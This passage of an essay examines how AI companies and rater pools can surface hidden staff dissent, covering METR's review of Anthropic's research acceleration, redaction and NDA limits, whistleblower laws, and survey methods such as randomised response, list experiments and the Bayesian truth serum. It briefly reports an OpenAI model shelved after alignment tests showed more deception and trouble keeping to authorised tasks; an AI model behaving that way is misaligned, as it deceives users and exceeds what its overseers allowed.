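Anthropic may be right that staff tend to overrate its models. In a survey of 130 employees in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, let alone what a model they have barely used could do with better tools. Some respondents may have had no settled view to hide, which a larger or more anonymous survey wouldn't fix.

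### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can check a company's account without having to work there afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October, and did as much work as two or three full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews with staff, examined internal data and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were likely improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

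This finding was relevant to Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

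METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models.

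Someone at Anthropic wrote down a doubt in the private version of the August report, but the public version gave a firmer answer. Staff silence therefore can't explain the gap between them. An evaluator who could read both versions found the problem, which a confidential staff survey wouldn't have detected.

The public can only partly check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might have reached a different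 conclusion.

### Silence by contract

Evaluators may also leave things out because they have signed an agreement. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under similar terms in October. They reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that their conclusions had not changed. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

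METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether missing evidence matters, even if they can't see it.

A veto is harder to detect than a redaction, because the public sees only the reviews that were not vetoed. Anthropic reduced this problem in the spring by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if no review appeared.

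Lifting contractual limits on publication would let evaluators publish what they already wanted to say, but it wouldn't help an employee who stays quiet because she thinks her colleagues disagree with her. Her silence also leaves no redaction to alert readers that something is missing. Evaluators might also hold back because they need the company's permission to return. METR published criticism of Anthropic despite this need, but outsiders can't tell whether it led METR to soften anything.

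Contracts that silence departing employees can also mislead the remaining staff about what their former colleagues think. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from revealing that the terms existed. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Until then, current employees might have seen worried colleagues leave without complaint and concluded that those colleagues had no concerns.

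### Reporting channels and legal protection

The main laws and policies protect people who report a danger, but they differ in whom they cover.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Bans retaliation for certain reports and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel |
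| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Bans retaliation for reports made internally or to authorities, and for public disclosures in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | As introduced, would ban retaliation for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or violations, and stop companies from making people sign these rights away |

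In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. In its safety policy that year, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

These measures mainly address fear, and each leaves some people unprotected. SB 53 covers reports to managers with the power to act, California's attorney general or federal authorities, but not to a private research group such as METR. That limit matters because OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over information and outside contacts. The employee must also reasonably believe the company has broken the act or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who only thinks a test was too short may not qualify,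 and a paid rater working for a contractor isn't the developer's employee.

None of these rules is designed to correct mistaken beliefs about colleagues. Under SB 53, a large developer must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If one of the nine evaluators used the anonymous channel, the directors would learn of her concern, but the other eight might not, and each could go on believing that everyone else was satisfied with the draft.

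A company could correct such mistakes by telling the whole team how many members had privately raised a concern about a release, much as the researchers in Riyadh told men the true figure for their session. Protection from retaliation could also correct some of these mistakes, if colleagues who had been afraid then spoke openly.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Companies sometimes act on unwelcome findings without anyone going to a regulator. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to tasks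 users had authorised. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The case is evidence against the idea that bad news never reaches those who decide on releases. It doesn't show whether staff felt free to speak, because a failed test can stop a release even if nobody wants to be the first to object. A company that sets its standards in advance depends less on individual courage, if it applies them. But staff still have to speak up when they see a fault the tests don't cover or think the standard is too low. And once a model saturates the tests, as Opus 4.6 did, the company has to rely on people's judgement again.

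## Does anonymity make answers more honest?

A company that relies on people's judgement could ask for it anonymously, but an answer can be anonymous to one person and not to another. Suppose the nine evaluators vote on the draft safety report using handwritten slips that their manager collects. The evaluators don't learn how one another voted, but the manager may recognise their handwriting.

### Hidden from whom?

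Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that a sensitive question distorts an answer only when four conditions all hold. The respondent has someone in mind, thinks that person could learn or guess the answer, believes that person prefers a particular answer, and expects to be harmed for giving a different one. Anonymity removes only the second condition. For example, a manager who wants a release to go ahead still wants it and could still punish an objector, but doesn't know who objected.

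| Who can't see the answer | Example | Fear this removes | Fear that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | Each evaluator emails the manager separately | Looking foolish or disloyal to colleagues | Punishment by the manager |
| Employer or client | An outside firm collects named answers and passes on only totals | Losing a job, a contract or shares | A leak, or the firm's disapproval |
| Researcher | A private coin flip makes every individual answer ambiguous | Exposure through a leak or a court order | That the method doesn't really work |

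A rater who works alone already has the first protection but may lack the second. The Anthropic staff who discussed Jacob Coxon's warning in a group chat seem to have had little to fear from one another, so hiding their answers from peers would have added little protection.

Secrecy does not remove some other causes of misleading answers. Blair and colleagues count respondents themselves among the people whose disapproval matters, so a rater who is reluctant to admit even to herself that she approved a dangerous answer may still deny it in a completely secret survey. Their theory also assumes that each respondent has a true answer to hide, so it doesn't cover raters with non-attitudes, who have no real opinion on the question.

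### Group pressure behind partitions

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tested what happens when people answer privately but can still see a group's answers. They adapted Asch's line-matching experiment for 101 students in New York. Each student made 36 judgements, and on 24 of them the other three group members all gave the same wrong answer.

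In the face-to-face version, the other three were actors. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights appeared to show the others' choices. The table gives the average number of times a student repeated the group's error.

| Condition | Errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
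| Anonymous, after writing an answer on a pad and then erasing it | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 |

Anonymity on its own reduced errors by only about a sixth. It might have reduced them further if more students had realised that the others couldn't tell who was answering. Some of the remaining errors probably had nothing to do with fear. Hiding a student's identity weakens what Deutsch and Gerard call *normative* influence, which comes from wanting to meet others' expectations, but not *informational* influence, which comes from treating others' answers as evidence.

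The prize more than doubled the errors, although it rewarded accuracy and nobody could see who had answered. Seven of the 15 students in this condition said they had felt obligated to the rest of the group. A team bonus might put similar pressure on raters who never learn one another's names.

Writing an answer down first helped far more than anonymity did. Even the erasable pad, which only the student saw, cut the errors by a third. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the unsigned sheet worked better because students felt somebody might still read it. Each condition had only 11 to 15 students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a company can easily apply the lesson to an evaluator pool by collecting everyone's judgement before anyone sees anyone else's.

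### Interviewers and private forms

People admit to more when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks the questions. Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, questioned more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. Some answered an interviewer, others entered their answers into a computer, and a third group used a computer that also read the questions aloud. More people reported using illegal drugs when they entered their own answers, especially when the computer read the questions aloud.

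Tourangeau and Smith also review earlier comparisons. In one, people reported drinking about 35 per cent more alcohol when they answered on a computer than when they answered an interviewer. A study of 1,000 women in Chicago separated the effect of the computer from the effect of privacy. It found that answering without an interviewer made a difference, whether on paper or on a screen, and that using a computer made little difference in itself.

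These studies mostly assume that a higher figure for an embarrassing behaviour is more accurate. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* tested that assumption by checking recent graduates' answers against university records. Höglinger and Jann's summary of the result in *More is not always better* (2018) says that graduates concealed poor grades most often from a telephone interviewer, but that concealment remained high when they answered a recorded voice or a website. The review *Sensitive questions in surveys* finds that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation.

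Raters already type their answers into a form, so their clients already get most of the honesty gained by removing an interviewer. Any remaining pressure on raters would come from whoever receives the form.

### Randomised response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to hide an answer even from the researcher. In one common version of this *randomised response* technique, each person tosses a coin without showing the researcher. A person who gets heads answers truthfully, and one who gets tails says "yes" whatever the truth is.

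Suppose a researcher asks 200 raters, "In the past month, have you marked an answer harmless that you privately thought was harmful?" If π is the share who have really done so, then

share saying "yes" = 1/2 + π/2

and therefore

π = 2 × (share saying "yes") − 1

If 120 of the 200 raters (60 per cent) say "yes", the estimate is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20 per cent. About 100 raters got tails and said "yes" automatically, so about 20 of the other 100 said "yes" truthfully.

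Only 40 of those 120 raters would have given a false rating, including 20 who got tails and would have said "yes" anyway. A client who saw one rater's "yes" would therefore know only that the chance that this rater had given a false rating had risen from one in five to one in three. A "no" does reveal the truth, but in this case nobody minds giving that answer.

The coins make the estimate less precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance produces, is

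2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. For a direct question that everyone answers honestly, it would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 3 points. The researcher would need 1,200 raters instead of 200 to make up the difference. With 200, randomised response is the better choice only if fear would lower the direct figure by more than about 6.5 points and the coins would remove that fear completely.

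### List experiments

A list experiment hides a sensitive answer inside a count. Blair and colleagues describe one in a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. One group heard four statements, such as "You met a politician personally to discuss his or her candidacy", and said how many were true of them, but not which. A second group heard the same four plus "You received money from a party or politician". Because people were assigned to the groups at random, any difference between the average counts should come from the extra statement.

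The published counts average 1.73 in the first group and 1.93 in the second, which implies that about 20 per cent had received money. A third group heard a different fifth statement, that they had voted for someone *because* of the money, and averaged 1.96, which implies about 23 per cent. The true share who voted for someone because of the money can't be larger than the share who received it, but each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance can easily produce a 3-point difference.

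List experiments are noisy because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and the other statements add variation to the answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with 2,000 people and typical lists, a list experiment has a standard error of 4.09 points, compared with 1.10 for a direct question. The list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise. Researchers can halve its variance by giving everyone two lists and putting the sensitive statement in one of them, but it would still be much less precise than a direct question.

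A count of zero or five also reveals a person's answer to the sensitive statement. Anyone who says all five statements are true has admitted to it, and anyone who says none are true has denied it, which is a problem if they wanted to hide that answer.

### Checking the methods against the truth

In November 2011, voters in Mississippi rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before had found 44 per cent planning to oppose it, but 57.6 per cent voted "no". For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro later sampled 2,655 people who had voted and compared what they told telephone interviewers with the official results for their counties.

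The direct question underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 points in most counties. The list experiment came closer, and randomised response came closer still. Rosenfeld and colleagues had chosen 19 counties where they expected voters to be unusually reluctant to admit voting "no", so an error of 20 points is not typical. The results still show that large distortions occur and that list experiments and randomised response can remove much of the distortion.

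Höglinger and Jann found no such benefit among people who more closely resemble raters. They recruited 6,505 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and offered a $2 bonus for winning a dice game that was easy to cheat at. In one version they could identify each cheater, and in the other they could estimate the number of cheaters from the odds of winning. They then asked the workers whether they had cheated. Randomised response with forced answers, like the coin flip above, did no better than asking directly.

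Another version, the *crosswise model*, asks people only whether their answers to two questions are the same or different. One question is sensitive, and the other is a harmless question for which the share of "yes" answers is already known. This got more cheats to admit cheating, but it also classified honest workers as cheats.

Careless answers could raise the estimate of cheating. Suppose nobody has cheated and a quarter of people would say "yes" to the harmless question. If everyone follows the instructions, 75 per cent will report that their answers to the two questions are the same. If a fifth of them click at random instead, the figure drops to 70 per cent, and the formula estimates that 10 per cent cheated. A researcher who assumed that a higher estimate meant more honest answers would count this as a success.

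Randomised response can also fail because some people who understand it worry that others will take an innocent "yes" for a confession. Vosgerau (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, reports this worry in nine experiments. In the example with 200 raters, suppose 30 of those who get tails refuse to say "yes". Only 90 will then say it, or 45 per cent, and the estimate will be *minus* 10 per cent. Vosgerau found some negative estimates, and others that were lower than those from a direct question. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the question presented it as desirable.

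The conflicting results may partly reflect how much privacy people already had. The Mississippi voters spoke to an interviewer, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers answered on a website, so extra secrecy could make less difference to the workers. Rosenfeld and colleagues also gave their respondents a practice round. In a laboratory game, Blume, Lai and Lim, in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, found that people answered truthfully significantly more often with randomisation than without it. A company that wants to use the technique on raters should first test it on a question whose true answer it knows.

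### How large is the distortion?

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments in which researchers had expected people to misreport, and compared each result with the answers to a direct question. The decimals in the table below come from the article's *Errata*, which state some of the averages more precisely. A positive figure means people claimed something more often when asked directly than in the list experiment.

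| Subject | Average difference, in points | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | +14.2 | 21 |
| Criticism of an authoritarian regime | −8 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | −8.4 | 19 |
| Having voted | +7 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | +3.8 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | −1 | 12 |

The last three averages are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. However, in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick found that a list experiment reduced the share of people who claimed to have voted in a US telephone survey. Across all the behaviours researchers expected people to hide, the average was only −3.5 points.

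Questions about a government that can imprison its critics produced some of the largest gaps. For AI staff and raters, the nearest equivalent would be a question about their employer or client, where the penalties for criticism would be much milder. None of the studies measured false ratings, so the table gives only a rough idea of what to expect.

The comparison may also understate the problem, because it relies on the list experiment being accurate, and in Mississippi the list experiment missed part of the "no" vote. Even a modest bias can reverse a reward model's ranking when opinion is closely divided, as in the bathroom cleaners example.

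### Raters, red-teamers and small teams

The choice of method depends heavily on how many people are available. This table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for a view that 20 per cent of people hold. It assumes random samples, honest answers and lists with the average spread that Blair and colleagues found.

| People asked | Direct question | Randomised response | List experiment |
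|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 raters | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 red-teamers | 6 | 15 | 29 |
| 15 safety staff | 10 | 25 | 48 |

With 2,000 raters, any of the three methods could reveal a large gap between ratings and private views, such as the one between 45 and 60 per cent in the bathroom example. But Blair and colleagues show that a list experiment can't reliably detect a bias of 10 points, even with that many people. They also find that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

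In a simpler test, the company could randomly choose 1,000 raters to answer a direct question in the client's own system, under their worker numbers, and another 1,000 to answer it for a university that promises to pass on only totals. The difference between the groups would show how much the client's presence changes what raters say, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The test would not detect the effect of any fear that remained despite the university's promise.

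For a pool of 40 red-teamers, the coin-flip and list methods would add more error than they could plausibly remove. An outside researcher would learn more by asking the red-teamers directly and keeping their names from the client, provided the red-teamers trust the researcher.

The safety team differs because a company would normally ask all 15 people rather than a sample. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the count would be exact, whereas randomised response would still add error from the coin flips. If three of the 15 are worried, the estimate would typically be off by three or four people, and about one time in five it would be negative. Nobody should base a release decision on it. In a team this small, people have to trust whoever is asking, because no statistical method can protect them and still give a useful answer.

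### The costs of anonymity

Anonymity also breaks down most easily in small groups. If a survey of 15 people asks for each person's job and length of service, the answers may identify the team's only senior red-teamer. Totals can also reveal individual answers. A unanimous result reveals every member's view, and if four people report a concern in March and three do so in April, after one colleague has left, everyone can guess who the fourth was.

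Randomised response has a similar weakness if people answer the same question repeatedly. Someone with no concern has a 1 in 2 chance of saying "yes" each month, but a 1 in 32 chance of saying it five months running. If 20 per cent of staff are worried, there is about an 89 per cent chance that a person who says "yes" five times in a row is one of them.

To protect anonymity, a company can leave out questions about people's jobs and refuse to report on groups below a certain size. But then it can't tell whether, for example, the people who ran a test trust it less than the people who only read the results.

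Anonymous answers are also hard to follow up. A company that learns only that three out of 15 people are worried doesn't know which test to repeat. Anthropic contacted five respondents after its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Anonymity would have protected them from any pressure, but it would also have prevented anyone from clearing up misunderstandings. An inbox that lets staff reply under a false name allows some conversation, though an engineer can still reveal who she is by describing a log file that only she examined.

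Research on raters has the same difficulty. A researcher needs to match each person's private answers with their paid ratings to distinguish a rater who hides a view from one who has no settled view. Complete anonymity makes that impossible. An outside researcher could hold the matching codes and destroy them afterwards, which would protect raters from the client, but raters would have to trust the researcher.

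People may also take less care when nobody can connect them with their answers. In three studies with college students, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012, *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*) found that complete anonymity sometimes led students to report more socially undesirable things about themselves, but consistently made their answers less accurate and less thoughtful.

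Carelessness in an anonymous survey could look like hidden dissent. Suppose a rater honestly marks 4 of 20 answers "harmful" for the client, then clicks at random in the anonymous survey and marks about 10. A researcher might conclude that she had been hiding her belief that six more answers were harmful. Repeating some items within the anonymous survey would help catch this.

Anonymity also lets people make accusations without risking their reputation, answer several times, or take part without belonging to the group. Single-use passwords prevent the last two. If staff draw the passwords from a box instead of receiving them by email, the company can't keep a list of who has which password.

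Verified anonymous signing is a compromise for petitions and open letters. Someone outside the company checks that each signatory works there, then publishes the number of signatures without the names. Readers learn that real employees signed, but colleagues and managers don't learn which ones. The person checking still knows who signed, so they should delete the records afterward. They should also accept proof of employment that doesn't pass through the company's email system.

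A cryptographic tool called a *ring signature* could remove the need for that trust. It proves that someone on a list signed a document without revealing who, although everyone on the list needs a digital key first. Neither method helps much when the list is short. Worried staff who saw forty verified signatures from a company of 2,000 would learn that others share their concern, but three signatures from a team of 15 would mostly lead people to guess who had signed.

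## Which questions and payments reveal hidden dissent?

Anonymity controls who can see an answer. A company can also change when it asks, what else it asks, and what it pays for, and some of these changes cost almost nothing.

### Private answers before discussion

The easiest change is to have everyone write down a judgement before anyone speaks. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment repeated far fewer of the group's errors when they had first written down an answer. The best evidence from real decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult new drugs and devices. Members used to vote aloud, one after another. Since 2007 they have voted at the same time and seen each other's votes only afterwards.

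*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from before and after the change.

| Outcome | Voting in turn | Voting together |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that ended in a unanimous vote | about 45% | 26% |
| Recommended and approved drugs that later left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later needed one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

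A boxed warning is a prominent notice of severe side effects that the FDA can require on a drug's package insert. The committees recommended 67 per cent of drugs before the change and 72 per cent after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter. But problems had had less time to appear in the newer drugs, and once the analysis allowed for that, only the fall in new boxed warnings was clearly more than chance.

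Researchers disagree about why the change worked. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimate that about half of the experts would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that they did so in 9 per cent of votes cast in turn. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* instead credits the discussion before the vote, in which members who couldn't wait to see how others voted asked one another more questions and shared the talking time more evenly. Either way, the experts may have been deferring to people they thought knew more, so the FDA's experience doesn't show that they had been afraid to disagree.

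A related rule is to let the most senior person speak last, though the evidence for it is indirect. *Expert Status and Performance* found that the expert with the highest standing in a group often did worse than the group's average after discussion, so little is lost by making that person wait. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that members of one FDA panel who spoke later were more likely to vote in the minority. The study covered only meetings with a voting minority, so it excluded any in which everyone conformed.

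Discussion can still be useful after people have given independent first answers. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people judged whether research findings would replicate, then saw feedback, discussed the findings and judged again. In the second round, 80 per cent moved towards the correct answer. Seeing other people's votes can also help when there is too much for one person to read. In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016), earlier votes seem to have steered people towards the good explanations in online courses. Nine evaluators who have all read the same report don't need help finding what to read.

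Raters should also have a "no preference" button, since a forced choice records a vote even from raters who have no opinion. But dissenters who are nervous can also use the button to avoid stating their view. If many raters choose "no preference" for the client but pick a side in a private survey, they probably had a view when they pressed the button.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

Groups discuss a question more thoroughly when their members start out disagreeing. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied 135 groups of three choosing among four job candidates. In most groups, each member knew only some of the facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew.

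When all three members of a group began by favouring the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7 per cent) found the best one. When they began by favouring different wrong candidates, 12 of 46 did (26 per cent). When one member of a divided group already favoured the best candidate, 26 of 42 did (62 per cent). Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that began in agreement, and brought up more of the facts. Dissenters can therefore help a group even when they are wrong. If they hide their views, the group probably loses that benefit.

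Some companies try to get the same benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option regardless of their own view. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments that tested this approach. In the first, people who all favoured low compensation for an injury discussed the case by computer, separated by partitions. The arguments on their screens were scripted, and in some groups the script included a person who wanted a high sum. Participants learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it.

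People who faced a real dissenter considered both sides, while those who heard the same words from a devil's advocate mostly thought up more support for their own position. In the second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and graded people's solutions to a management problem. People who faced real dissent did better than those who faced any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who everybody knew believed the argument.

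These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether a group reached the right decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found that devil's advocates improve group decisions, so appointing one is probably better than having no opposition. It might also make it easier for a silent evaluator to join in, though Nemeth's experiments didn't test this. But an appointed critic doesn't show the manager how many people privately agree with the criticism.

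### Asking what others will say

To reveal hidden dissent, a private survey needs two questions: "Is this answer harmful?" and "What percentage of the people taking this private survey will say it is?" The second question is a practical way to measure second-order beliefs because the company can check each prediction against the survey's result.

A third question, about what raters expect their colleagues to tell the client, helps separate ignorance from fear. If raters predict that 65 per cent of their colleagues will call the answer harmful in private but only 10 per cent will say so to the client, they already know that their colleagues are holding back.

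### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, proposed a way to use such predictions to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. In this method, the *Bayesian truth serum*, people score well if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, a kind of average that multiplies numbers instead of adding them.

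Suppose 40 per cent of a group call a model "unsafe" and 60 per cent call it "safe", but everyone had predicted 20 per cent and 80 per cent respectively.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40% | 20% | ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 |
| Safe | 60% | 80% | ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 |

People who said "unsafe" score higher, although they are the minority. Each person is also scored on how accurate their prediction was, with zero for a perfect prediction and a negative score otherwise. Here everyone would lose 0.10 points for predicting 20 per cent when the true figure was 40.

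The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose those who think the model unsafe expect 30 per cent of the group to agree with them, while those who think it safe expect only 15 per cent to say "unsafe". An evaluator who thinks it unsafe then reasons as follows. About 30 per cent will say "unsafe", but the other 70 per cent will predict 15 per cent, which pulls the average prediction down to about 18. She therefore expects "unsafe" to be more common than predicted. The same calculation for both kinds of evaluator, treating their guesses as certain, gives these expected scores:

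| What the evaluator privately thinks | Expected score for saying "unsafe" | Expected score for saying "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsafe | +0.49 | −0.14 |
| The model is safe | −0.10 | +0.03 |

Each does better by being honest.

This result holds only if the group is large, its members would all draw the same conclusions from the same information, and everyone else answers honestly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score to train language models, notes, as Prelec did, that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero if people already know how common each answer is, or if they give the same answer for different reasons. A company that publishes the results of every survey would therefore weaken the incentive to be honest in the next one.

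The score can also reward a false consensus. The sycophancy study describes a group that scored well because its answers had all converged on one option while its predictions had not. For example, if every answer is "safe" and the predicted share of "safe" answers was 80 per cent, each answer scores ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 points.

Fear is a bigger problem for paid raters. In the example, an evaluator who thinks the model unsafe expects to gain about 0.62 points by saying so, or 62 cents if each point is worth $1. If she also thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the client will identify her and end a contract worth $2,000, her expected loss is $20. The company would then have to pay more than $32 a point to make honesty worthwhile. The payment can also make the fear worse, because paying raters for their answers requires a record of who gave which answer.

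Companies that use the method must decide what to tell respondents about it. Prelec suggested assuring them that honesty pays best, but not explaining the formula. Lehmann (2024, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*) objects that this assurance may be untrue, and therefore deceptive, because honesty pays best only on average and only if all the method's assumptions hold. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and considered the evidence that they work limited and mostly weak. Small groups are a particular problem. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues point out that the truth serum's mathematics relies on large samples, although most experiments had used small ones.

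### Surprisingly popular answers

The same two questions can help choose an answer rather than set payments. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* explains the rule, which is to favour the option that more people choose than the group predicted. In the example, the rule favours "unsafe" even though most people said "safe", because 40 per cent chose "unsafe" and the group predicted only 20 per cent.

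People with special knowledge often know that others lack it. Suppose a few evaluators discover that a safety test was faulty. They will say "unsafe" and predict that most of their colleagues, who haven't heard about the fault, will say "safe". Those colleagues will also predict that most people will say "safe", so "unsafe" will be more common than the group predicted.

Pluralistic ignorance can make an answer surprisingly popular, meaning more common than people predicted, even when nobody has special knowledge. If evaluators underestimate how many colleagues share their doubts about a model, "unsafe" will be surprisingly popular whether or not the model is unsafe. People running an evaluator pool should therefore treat a surprisingly popular answer as a sign that its members have misjudged one another, and investigate safety separately. Looking for surprisingly popular answers also works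 only if people answer honestly. If everyone in a public vote hides the same doubt and expects the others to hide it too, no answer will be surprisingly popular.

### Paying for agreement or for information

A company could pay raters whenever their answers match those of a randomly chosen colleague, without asking for predictions. This rewards falsification, as scoring raters on agreement does, because a rater who expects to be outnumbered earns more by hiding her view.

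*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, pays a rater for how well her report helps predict a colleague's. Suppose the company knows that raters who find an answer harmful are usually in pools where 30 per cent say so, and that raters who find it harmless are usually in pools where 15 per cent call it harmful. The company then forecasts a 30 per cent chance that a rater's colleague will say "harmful" if she reports "harmful", and a 15 per cent chance if she reports "harmless". It pays her $1 minus the squared error of the forecast.

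A rater who privately thinks the answer harmful, and so expects 30 per cent of her colleagues to agree, can compare the two payments:

| Payment rule | She reports "harmful" | She reports "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for matching a colleague | 30 cents | 70 cents |
| Peer prediction | 79 cents | 77 cents |

A dissenting evaluator earns 40 cents more by hiding her view when payment depends on simple agreement, but under peer prediction she earns about 2 cents more by revealing it, because the honest report leads to the better forecast.

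Two cents is a small incentive, although the company could increase the payments. A more serious problem is that raters can earn more by all giving the same answer. If everyone always reports "harmless", the 15 per cent forecast is nearly right and each rater earns about 98 cents. No rater gains by being the only one to switch to "harmful". *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes this weakness of the original method, and later versions try to remove it.

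*Trick or treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which players of a repeated game learned to coordinate their answers. Raters who already share a wrong idea of what the client wants would have an obvious answer to coordinate on.

### Methods for comparing model answers

RLHF raters usually compare answers, and different pairs of answers aren't interchangeable. Since 2024 several research groups have adapted peer prediction to such comparisons.

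Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, pay each rater according to two colleagues' choices about a third answer. Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B. If she takes her own opinion as a clue to quality, she should expect a third answer, C, to beat B more often than it beats A. One colleague compares C with B, and another compares C with A. The payment is

payment = s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

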